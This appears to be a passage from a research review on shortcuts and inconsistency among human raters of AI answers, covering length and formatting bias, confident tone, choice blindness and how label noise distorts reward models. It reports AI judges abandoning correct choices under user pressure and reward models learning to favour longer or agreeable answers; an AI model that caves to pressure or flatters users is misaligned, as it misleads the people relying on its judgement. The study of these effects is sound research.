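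Other raters get better with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), a study of manipulation in AI-written dialogues, 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. The second time, they averaged 5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6, and felt more certain of their answers. The psychologists and communication experts also wrote down significantly more of the manipulator's intentions and the likely consequences, but the parents, teachers and adolescents did not.

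In this case, people worked faster the second time but also showed signs of more thought. They marked about the same number of techniques, but used the vague label "liking" 25% less and the more specific "labeling" 46% more. They also rated the work as more demanding, which would be surprising if they were relying on a simple rule.

Markiewicz and colleagues then used each set of labels to teach language models the same task. Models did slightly better with the later labels. When given 30 examples, one model's score rose from 0.521 with the earlier labels to 0.536 with the later ones. The score measures overlap with the raters' own labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

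That improvement is weaker evidence of competence than it seems. The researchers tested the models on labels that the same 25 people had produced in the main phase. The later labels might match these better because the group had settled into shared conventions by then, and a shared shortcut would raise the score just as a shared insight would. The researchers had also held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, so some of the change may have come from clearer instructions rather than practice. One of the five people they interviewed said that recurring patterns, such as repeated brand names, made the dialogues easier to classify. The other four did not mention this.

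### What raters say they do

Interviews can reveal rules that are hard to see in the labels alone. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had people rate 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of the raters judged 250 of the texts again and then discussed how they had worked. One said they looked first at the adjectives and then at the purpose of the text. If a text was meant to sell something, this rater felt a need to mark it as more subjective, even when it lacked the usual subjective adjectives. About a third of the texts were advertisements, so the rule could have affected many ratings.

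This is close to a private rule, but it may not be a shortcut. The rater had read the text, and someone could decide after careful thought that all advertising is subjective. The interview also does not show when the rater began using the rule.

One rater described a different kind of change. After several subjective texts in a row, this rater felt they might have started looking for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. Their standard shifted with the texts they had just read, so it could presumably shift back.

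The two raters agreed with each other much more the second time. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). But the raters may not have converged on a common approach, because Gailit and colleagues had chosen most of these texts for how far apart the original scores were. Some of those scores must have been extreme by accident, and a second rating would bring the two raters' scores closer together even if neither rater had changed.

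Studies of essay marking have looked more closely at raters' reasoning by asking them to think aloud. Vaughan's *Holistic Assessment* (1991) describes experienced markers who shared a scoring scale but read differently. One concentrated on grammar, for example, while others relied heavily on a first impression. Lumley found in *Assessment Criteria in a Large-Scale Writing Test* (2002) that markers had to reconcile their overall impression of an essay with a scale whose wording did not always fit it. In *What Goes Through an Examiner's Mind?* (2008), Suto and Greatorex found that examiners of British school papers used several strategies, from quickly matching a short answer against the mark scheme to scrutinising an unexpected one.

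These studies make it plausible that trained raters develop methods their instructions don't mention. But the markers were already experienced when the recordings began, so their methods could have taken years to form. Speaking aloud may also make people more deliberate than they would be when marking many essays alone.

Criteria can change for good reasons too. Kulesza and colleagues call this "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). Someone sorting web pages by whether they are about cooking may not have considered restaurant reviews until one appears, and then has to decide whether they count. Shankar and colleagues describe a similar "criteria drift" among people grading language model output in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade the output, but grading it helps them work out what their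 criteria are. A late label may therefore reflect a rater's considered judgement better than an early one, and a company that treats every change as a decline in quality could discard its best data.

### Telling the explanations apart

Four processes can change a rater's labels over a session, and each should leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Process | Likely effect on accuracy | Most distinctive sign |
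|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Falls on many kinds of item | Performance recovers after a rest |
| Learning the task | Rises, often with faster work | Labels move closer to careful verdicts from independent experts |
| Shifting standard | May rise or fall | The same item gets a different label depending on what came before it |
| New shortcut rule | Falls mainly where the cue is misleading | Choices follow the cue more closely than they did earlier |

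Fatigue, learning and the adoption of shortcuts can also occur together. A tired rater has more reason to adopt a shortcut, and practice may teach a rater which cues are easiest to use. Speed is little help in distinguishing learning from shortcut use, since both make raters faster. Agreement between raters is little help either, since it rises both when raters learn the task and when they adopt the same shortcut.

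Each study of real labelling rules out some possibilities. CIFAR-10H has known answers, so researchers can tell whether a worker is getting worse or improving, and the sudden drop and recovery it recorded suggests a temporary lapse. Markiewicz and colleagues and Gailit and colleagues collected repeat labels for the same texts, which removes differences in the material. However, they collected them only after a long stretch of other work or several months, and neither had an independent standard for deciding which label was better. Beck and colleagues can show that the same people's labels changed but not why, and the records of the three Setswana students have the same limitation.

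The experiments on choosing shares come closest to detecting a new rule as it forms. The researchers knew the value of every cue and could focus on choices where take-the-best and weighing the evidence gave different answers, so they could track how participants' use of each strategy changed from one block to the next. Participants saw a few clear cues and learned the result of every choice. None of these labelling studies ran the equivalent test for AI answers, which would check whether the same raters give more weight to a cue such as length late in a session than early on, with answer quality held constant.

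## Which shortcuts do people use when they compare AI answers?

People who compare AI answers often skip parts of them, and tend to prefer answers that are longer, more structured or more confident. They could prefer longer answers as a shortcut that saves reading, but also because they like detail or because longer answers are better on average. Most studies measure this preference without establishing its cause.

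### How much raters read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 online workers read 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The screen blurred all the text, and raters moved the mouse over the words to reveal them. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. The researchers call the resulting dataset PreferRead.

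In 54% of trials, raters re-read something. They re-read the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected answer in 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, which looks more like confirming a decision than looking for reasons to change it.

Participants seldom skipped words at the start of an answer, but skipped more and more towards the end. On average they skipped 21.7 words in rejected answers and 15.6 in chosen ones. In a separate measure, the mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds on 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompt. Even a careful reader would fall well short of 100%, because people pass quickly over words like "a" and "the".

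It can be sensible to read less of a rejected answer, since a rater has little reason to finish one that is clearly based on a misunderstanding of the question. But a rater may also reject an answer because they never reached its best part, and the mouse records don't show which happened. Raters who agreed with each other had covered about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%). This is only weakly reassuring, because raters who take the same shortcut also agree.

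Some people in a pilot study complained that revealing text with the mouse slowed them down, so the method may have encouraged skipping. But de Langis and colleagues removed the 1.9% of trials in which raters revealed less than a tenth of the words, and these may include choices made at a glance. Each person also compared only ten pairs, which is too few to show a rule forming over hours of work.

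Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse movements to track 59 Mechanical Turk workers as they questioned AI models about topics they did not know well. The workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, and some barely read the answer. The study probably understates how common this is, because the researchers screened workers partly on how much of the answers they viewed.

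When the workers compared two answers, reward models given only the text predicted their choices correctly about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A model that also used the gaze and mouse records predicted them correctly 64% of the time. People may spend longer on an answer because they like it, so this doesn't show that reading habits determined the choices.

Unpaid raters may also skip text. The French government runs a public website where volunteers compare anonymous AI models, and it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. In *compar:IA*, the paper describing the site, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead. They don't estimate how many do this.

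### Length

Length is the best-documented shortcut. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that crowd workers scored longer answers higher, but only up to the length at which repetition became a problem. If raters had always favoured the longer answer, scores would have kept rising with length, so at least some raters were paying attention to the content.

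*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want from AI answers with what they reward. It reanalyses the public PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people first said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual. They then wrote their own prompts and rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The survey did not cover length, formatting or refusal language, yet these features predicted ratings at least as well as text measures designed to capture the seven qualities.

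The weight people gave to length could be a sign of shortcuts, but their written comments suggest that it partly reflected taste. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. The median answer was also only 57 words, so judging by length would have saved little reading.

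### Lawyers and the longer answer

Legal documents contain much more text that a rater might skip. *JudgmentBench* recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. A single AI model wrote the answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs.

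The comparisons seemed to work much better than the rubric scores. Lawyers preferred the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. After the researchers pooled the judgements for each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for the comparisons and 0.15 for the rubric scores. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

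However, the answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who looked only at length would therefore have picked the intended answer much more often than the lawyers did. The lawyers clearly did not always choose the longer answer, but any preference for length would have made their comparisons look more accurate. The rubrics may also have missed the intended differences, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

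To test the role of length, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and showed them 300 pairs they had already judged. In each pair, the researchers kept the excellent answer but had the model rewrite the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target for the new version was 3,000.

| Comparison | Pairs | Chose the excellent answer when it was longer | Chose the excellent answer when it was shorter |
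|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

A simple model estimates how much of the original preference went with length. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer by an amount L, that being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and that everything else about the answers contributes a fixed amount Q:

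share choosing excellent when longer = 0.5 + Q + L

share choosing excellent when shorter = 0.5 + Q − L

Length's effect, L, is half the drop from 70.3% to 43.7%, or 13.3 percentage points. The excellent answers originally beat chance by 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of their advantage, and the remaining 7.0 points are Q. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

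The researchers stress that this is not necessarily bias. A good legal answer may be longer because it covers more exceptions and details, and a weak answer rewritten at three times the length may contain useful analysis missing from the original. The lawyers could have read both versions carefully and changed their minds for good reason.

Another result fits a crude rule somewhat better. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the intended winner 64.0% of the time when the answers differed least in length and 65.7% when they differed most. If every extra page had added something the lawyers valued, a bigger difference in length should have raised that rate more. But the extra material may have stopped being useful beyond a certain point. Padding the weaker answer without adding substance would be a cleaner test.

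Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, created pairs of this kind for general questions. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness), for instance by adding redundant phrases, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the exaggerated feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12). People may therefore like longer answers partly for what the extra words usually contain. But these answers were much shorter than legal memos, so the raters had less reason to skim.

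### Clinicians' choices and safety

A clear and thorough medical answer can still contain dangerous advice. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, so the researchers could check whether the preferred answer was also the safer one.

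Clinicians rarely chose the less safe answer, but their choices often did not reflect a difference in safety. In about 5,200 comparisons with full scores, they rated their chosen answer worse on harmlessness only 4.0% of the time and worse on accuracy 2.1% of the time. The chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of cases, and no better on any of the safety criteria in 19.8%. Most of these cases were ties, which is unsurprising on a five-point scale when both answers are safe.

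The same clinician gave both the scores and the preference, which may hide some conflicts. Someone who has decided that an answer is better overall may also score it as safer.

Elhassan and colleagues then tested which features best predicted the choices, using a measure of fit that is 0 when the features predict nothing and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, and a group of "surface" features scored 0.588. Whether an answer refused to help or referred the patient elsewhere predicted almost nothing.

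The surface group included length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness. Completeness is more than a surface feature in medicine, because leaving out a warning sign could harm a patient. The two groups of features also overlap a great deal, since a model with all of them reached only 0.731. Preferred answers were longer on average, but this analysis cannot show whether clinicians preferred the length or the fuller advice.

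### Formatting and wording

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several reward models, treating its labels as human choices. When only one answer used list-style formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time. Jargon had a smaller advantage, at 54.4%.

In the rewritten pairs, where the content stayed much the same, reward models strongly favoured the structured version, and they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. Most people therefore seem to have preferred the list too, which is good evidence that they respond to the formatting itself and not only to the better content that lists might come with.

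A rater who reads every word may prefer a list because it is easier to follow, and a rater in a hurry may prefer it because it looks organised. Since both make the same choice, a preference for lists isn't evidence that raters used them as a shortcut. A rater who values readable answers would stand by that choice after reflection.

Smaller features of wording can also predict people's choices, even if nobody follows a rule about them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that people's choices in preference datasets modestly favoured answers containing the phrase "rather than", in a comparison that controlled only for length. Most raters probably weren't looking for this phrase, but they may have liked the clear contrasts it often introduces.

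### Confident tone

The strongest evidence that a cue can mislead raters concerns confidence. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues instructed AI models to answer some questions authoritatively and others cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers marked the factual errors they found, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

The crowd workers found factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones, while the researchers found errors in 24.6% and 12.5%. The workers therefore judged the cautious answers less accurate, but the researchers' checks suggested they were more accurate, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

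The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, and each version of the instructions covered only some of the 300 answers. But the difference is large, and a preference for a certain tone cannot explain it, because the workers were asked to find errors.

The effect of tone on overall ratings is less clear. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with quality scores from a separate group of workers, but good answers may also sound more assertive. When the researchers showed workers answers to the wrong question, the workers also marked them as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can be true. This suggests that a general impression of an answer affects judgements of its details. A confident tone may create a good impression, and so could influence raters who have no rule about tone.

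A confident tone can be a very poor guide to whether an AI model's answer deserves trust. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no relationship between how assertive one model's answers sounded and how certain the model was internally, with a correlation of 0.064.

Tone can also help people reject mistakes. In a later experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI partner hedged only when it was wrong. People's acceptance of its mistakes fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of its correct contributions barely changed. But the researchers had to tell the AI where its mistakes were. When it relied on its own uncertainty instead, it also hedged on some correct contributions, and the fall in acceptance was not statistically significant. These people were deciding whether to accept one answer, so the result may not carry over to choosing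 between two.

### Agreement with the user

The evidence on flattery and agreement is mixed. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier research shows that human raters systematically reward answers that tell users what they want to hear. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had people compare answers to opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, people chose the version with added flattery and agreement only about half the time.

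One possible reason is that the raters in this experiment had not written the questions. Praise for someone else's "insightful question" may be easy to ignore or even irritating. Anthropic's raters, by contrast, chatted with a model and then rated its answers, so they saw it agree with their own views. An experiment could test this by having people judge answers to both their own opinions and other people's.

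Raters have to read at least part of an answer to notice that it agrees with them, whereas they can see its length without reading it. Raters who prefer an answer that shares their view may sincerely think it is correct, and would then make the same choice after careful thought. A preference for agreement is therefore weak evidence that a rater is saving effort, even if it is a bad thing to train a model on.

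### Opening words

An answer's first words have an advantage because people are most likely to read them. Termignon and colleagues list "prefix bias", the disproportionate influence of an answer's opening on preferences, among the known problems with preference data. However, the study they cite for it examined reward models rather than people.

The direct evidence from human raters is about attention. PreferRead raters skipped the ends of answers more than the beginnings. The workers in Chang and colleagues' study concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but looked more at the top middle of the left-hand one, so page layout also affects what people notice. Neither result shows that a better opening wins more votes. Judging by the opening may work quite well when an answer gives its conclusion in the first sentence.

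### Whether raters made the rule themselves

Raters may have preferred certain cues before they started the job. They may have learned at school that longer essays get better marks, or they may have always liked lists. Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, which suggests that at least some of these preferences are fairly stable. The reasons people gave for their choices also reflected their impressions of an answer more than its measurable features, so someone may favour longer answers without realising it.

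None of these studies shows a rater developing a rule on the job, since most combine each person's judgements or collect too few to reveal a change. *JudgmentBench* came closer to a long rating job, since each lawyer could work through up to 30 tasks in random order. But the better answer in the original pairs was almost always the longer one, so a lawyer who gradually began to rely on length would have appeared to be getting better at the task.

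## Do raters have considered values that differ from their quick ratings?

When a rater picks the longer answer without reading either one, the rating may hide the better judgement they would have reached after reading and thinking. But some raters may have no opinion about the two answers, and others may form one only when asked. In those cases the shortcut rule doesn't hide an existing opinion, although it can still affect the training data.

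### Answers without opinions

In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found evidence that many people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

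If people were gradually changing their minds, answers given four years apart should have matched less well than answers given two years apart, but they matched equally well. For one question, on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, a simple model fitted the answers almost perfectly. It assumes that some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, then

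share taking the same side twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

Under this model, if 65% of people take the same side in two successive interviews, only 30% have a fixed opinion. Other questions fit the model less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

Converse later called these unstable answers "non-attitudes". Unclear questions could also make answers unstable. But people with a special interest in an issue answered the same questions more consistently, so unclear wording probably doesn't explain all of the instability.

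A rater comparing two nearly identical replies to "Hello" may not prefer either one. If they always choose the longer reply, their labels will show a consistent preference for length that they don't have.

### Preferences formed while answering

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while stating it. It opens with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third umpire's view best describes many complex or unfamiliar choices.

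The main evidence is that people rank the same options differently depending on how researchers ask. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets. The safer one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named a selling price for each bet, 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

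According to Slovic, people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win because a price is also an amount of money, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning. Raters could be inconsistent in the same way if they score two answers separately and then choose between them.

People may also rely more on simple rules when they choose. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and were asked to fill it in so that the two were equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and colleagues suggest that choosing encourages people to pick the option that is best on the most important feature, because this is easy to do and justify.

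Reward models mostly learn from choices, so asking raters to choose may encourage them to rely on one feature. But the feature in this experiment was the number of lives saved, which people had good reason to consider important, so the result doesn't show that choosing makes people rely on something merely easy to see, such as length.

Preference reversals persisted in several experiments that raised the stakes, although economists had suspected that higher stakes would make people consistent. Two later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters repeat their task often but get little feedback, so experience alone may not make their preferences more stable.

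### How consistent are ratings of AI answers?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in the PRISM ratings and in PluriHarms, a second public dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be for an AI to help with various requests. They paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

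Many of these differences may have been reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs contained identical answers, so in the other 71 the person may have given different scores because the answers differed. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included, since it was about 55% in a check of 43,933 pairs.

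The other three PluriHarms pairs are a better test, because one researcher judged the two requests in each to be equivalent. A person's scores for the two requests still differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Gaps this large occurred in 24.2% of cases for the reactor pair, but in 5.0% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. A rater could reasonably see some difference between requests that the researcher judged equivalent.

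The researchers also examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person had scored exactly the same answer from the same model twice. They classified each case by its likely cause:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
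| Measurement artefact, such as not reading | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The classification also relied partly on whether a stable preference about the content seemed plausible, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. A person might also score the same greeting differently after seeing a better or worse one from another model.

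### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Inconsistent ratings would matter less if their errors cancelled out. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. The main text reports that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In a simulation described in an appendix, with five raters per request, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half took part and for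 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

The ratio may not be a good measure of careful judgement. A rater who gives 95 to every request that mentions weapons will look very consistent on that theme, while one who separates a history question from a request for bomb instructions will have more varied scores. Filtering by this ratio could keep raters who follow a crude rule and remove those who read closely. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but it does not show that the more consistent raters were right.

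Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to several objections, including that the raters were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the type of content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies, but people who pass such checks can still lose concentration later.

Another objection is that better statistical models could handle the noise, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different causes of noise need different remedies, because a non-attitude contains nothing to recover, while a constructed preference may reflect something the rater cares about. They add that the inconsistent raters leaned towards lower harm scores, which ordinary noise models handle poorly.

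The researchers are more cautious about two other possible objections, that existing methods work well enough and that the problem is too rare to matter. They say systematic errors may survive averaging, but they don't know how common these errors are or whether they affect trained models. They did not test whether filtering raters produces a better reward model. They answer concerns about cost by saying that repeating a small share of items would already be informative. Even if human feedback becomes less important as other training methods spread, they expect it to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

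### Reasons for choices that raters did not make

People can fail to notice when someone attributes the opposite choice to them, which psychologists call choice blindness. This suggests that raters may not have firm preferences. In a 2005 experiment, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and often explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

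Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same method with AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer alone and asked for a reason. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the rejected answer, with a heading that called it the worker's choice. Workers objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged.

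The written reasons make this result less dramatic. AI raters sorted them by which answer they referred to, and Wu's account describes manual checks of the results:

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

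In about a fifth of cases, therefore, workers clearly defended an answer they had rejected. In one, a worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate. In about a third of cases, however, the worker seems to have remembered the answer they had chosen and written about that. Eleven workers objected at least once, and another nine described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some workers who didn't object had still noticed something.

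The 91% also doesn't measure errors in preference labels. The workers chose before the swap, and an ordinary rating tool would have recorded their choices correctly. Someone may have a sound reason for a choice and forget it a moment later, especially when the other answer is no longer on the screen. The experiment does show that a rater's explanation can be unreliable evidence of how they chose. For example, a rater who picked an answer for its length could sincerely say they chose it for its accuracy.

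Wu also tested whether AI judges would be harder to fool. Fifteen models, all since overtaken by newer ones, compared 200 pairs and gave their reasons. Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

Hiding a model's earlier reasons made four of the fifteen models significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 51.7%. Six models almost always caught the error either way. Open pressure worked much better than false attribution. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time, so replacing people with these models would have exchanged one weakness for another.

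### What unstable labels could do to a reward model

In the last part of the study, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data after randomly reversing some of the labels. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma, with 2 billion. The test labels stayed unchanged.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts what should happen. If raters choose answer A with probability P and a share f of all labels is reversed, the new share of labels favouring A is

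(1 − f) × P + f × (1 − P)

Suppose 73% of raters prefer A, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. Reversing 30% of the labels leaves 59% in favour of A and shrinks the gap to about 0.37. A still scores higher, so a test that only checks which answer is ahead would miss the change.

Wu's results broadly fit this prediction. With 30% of labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points and stayed above 61%. But its average score gap halved with just 16.3% of labels reversed, and Gemma's halved with 32.6%. Noise can therefore weaken a reward model considerably before its accuracy on the usual test falls much.

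The errors had a larger effect when they were concentrated on close pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed which answer DeBERTa preferred in about 40% of test cases, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. A shortcut rule could have a similarly concentrated effect if raters use it mainly when two answers seem equally good.

The noisier models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half the labels reversed, the ordinary correlation fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, reached 0.39.

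Randomly reversing labels does not favour longer answers. Reversing 50% of them removes any information about what raters preferred, so the link between reward and length at that point probably comes from the reward model rather than the raters. A reward model's preference for length is therefore harder to trace back to a raters' shortcut, because inconsistent labels alone might strengthen it.

Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. That model's own picks beat a random choice by 0.335 points. Picks by a model trained with half the labels reversed were no better than random, which is unsurprising because those labels were pure noise. But the noisy model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores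 would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

### Would more time or reasons change a rating?

None of these experiments had people rate the same AI answers quickly and then again after careful thought. Wu asked workers for their reasons only after they had chosen, and didn't let them revise their choices. The repeated scores in PRISM show that some ratings change, but not whether people gave the later ones more thought.

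Slower methods are not always better. The lawyers' rubric scores in *JudgmentBench* took longer than their comparisons but did worse. Giving reasons can also change a preference as well as reveal it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

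A useful experiment would have raters judge the same pairs of answers twice. A random half of the raters would read more carefully the second time, while the rest would repeat the task as before, to show how much ratings change without extra thought. If careful reading moved most raters' choices away from the longer answer in much the same way, that would be good evidence that raters have considered judgements their quick ratings don't reflect.

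### Is considered judgement the right target?

According to informed-preference views, what matters is what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. This is persuasive when a quick rating rests on a mistake. A rater who prefers a confident medical answer would presumably change their mind if they learned that it recommended a dangerous dose.

Economists use a similar idea when they treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to infer what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach pictures each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which they consider psychologically and philosophically problematic. If they are right, removing a rater's shortcuts will not necessarily reveal an underlying rational preference.

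Some philosophers reply that a person can try to make their judgements fit together without having a hidden rational self. Others point out that a sincere preference may depend on context, since someone can want a short answer at work and a long one at home. Even clear thinking may not settle a choice. A rater who spends an hour comparing a brief answer about garden soil with a thorough one may still find good reasons for either.

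A rater has a considered judgement if careful reading usually leads them to the same verdict, even if they had no view before they started thinking. Such consistency seems likely when one answer contains a serious error, and less likely when two good answers differ only in style. Slovic takes a similar view of difficult choices, and borrows the suggestion that researchers should act more like architects helping to build a defensible value than like archaeologists uncovering an existing one.

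Gigerenzer's work on one-cue rules is a reason not to dismiss quick judgements. The cities in that research had known populations, so researchers could measure a simple rule's accuracy however little thought it required. A rater's rule could pass a similar test on factual questions. When answers differ only in tone, there is no known correct answer to check against, so the case for the rule depends on whether people would endorse its results.

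### What the ratings are for

A developer's reason for asking for ratings also affects whether a shortcut is a fault, and what kind. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the second, evidence, they help establish a fact about the world or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

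Coyne doesn't discuss shortcut rules, but the distinction has clear consequences for a rater who always picks the longer answer:

| Role of the rater | What would be wrong with the rule | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | It departs from what the designers want | The designers' own verdicts |
| Evidence about facts | It makes the rating a less reliable guide to the truth | Facts or expert knowledge |
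| Evidence about a community | It misrepresents what people in the community think | A representative sample judging with care |
| Authority | The rater hasn't really considered the decision | Better conditions for deciding, without overruling the rater |

Under extension, the rule would be harmless if the designers also wanted longer answers. Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

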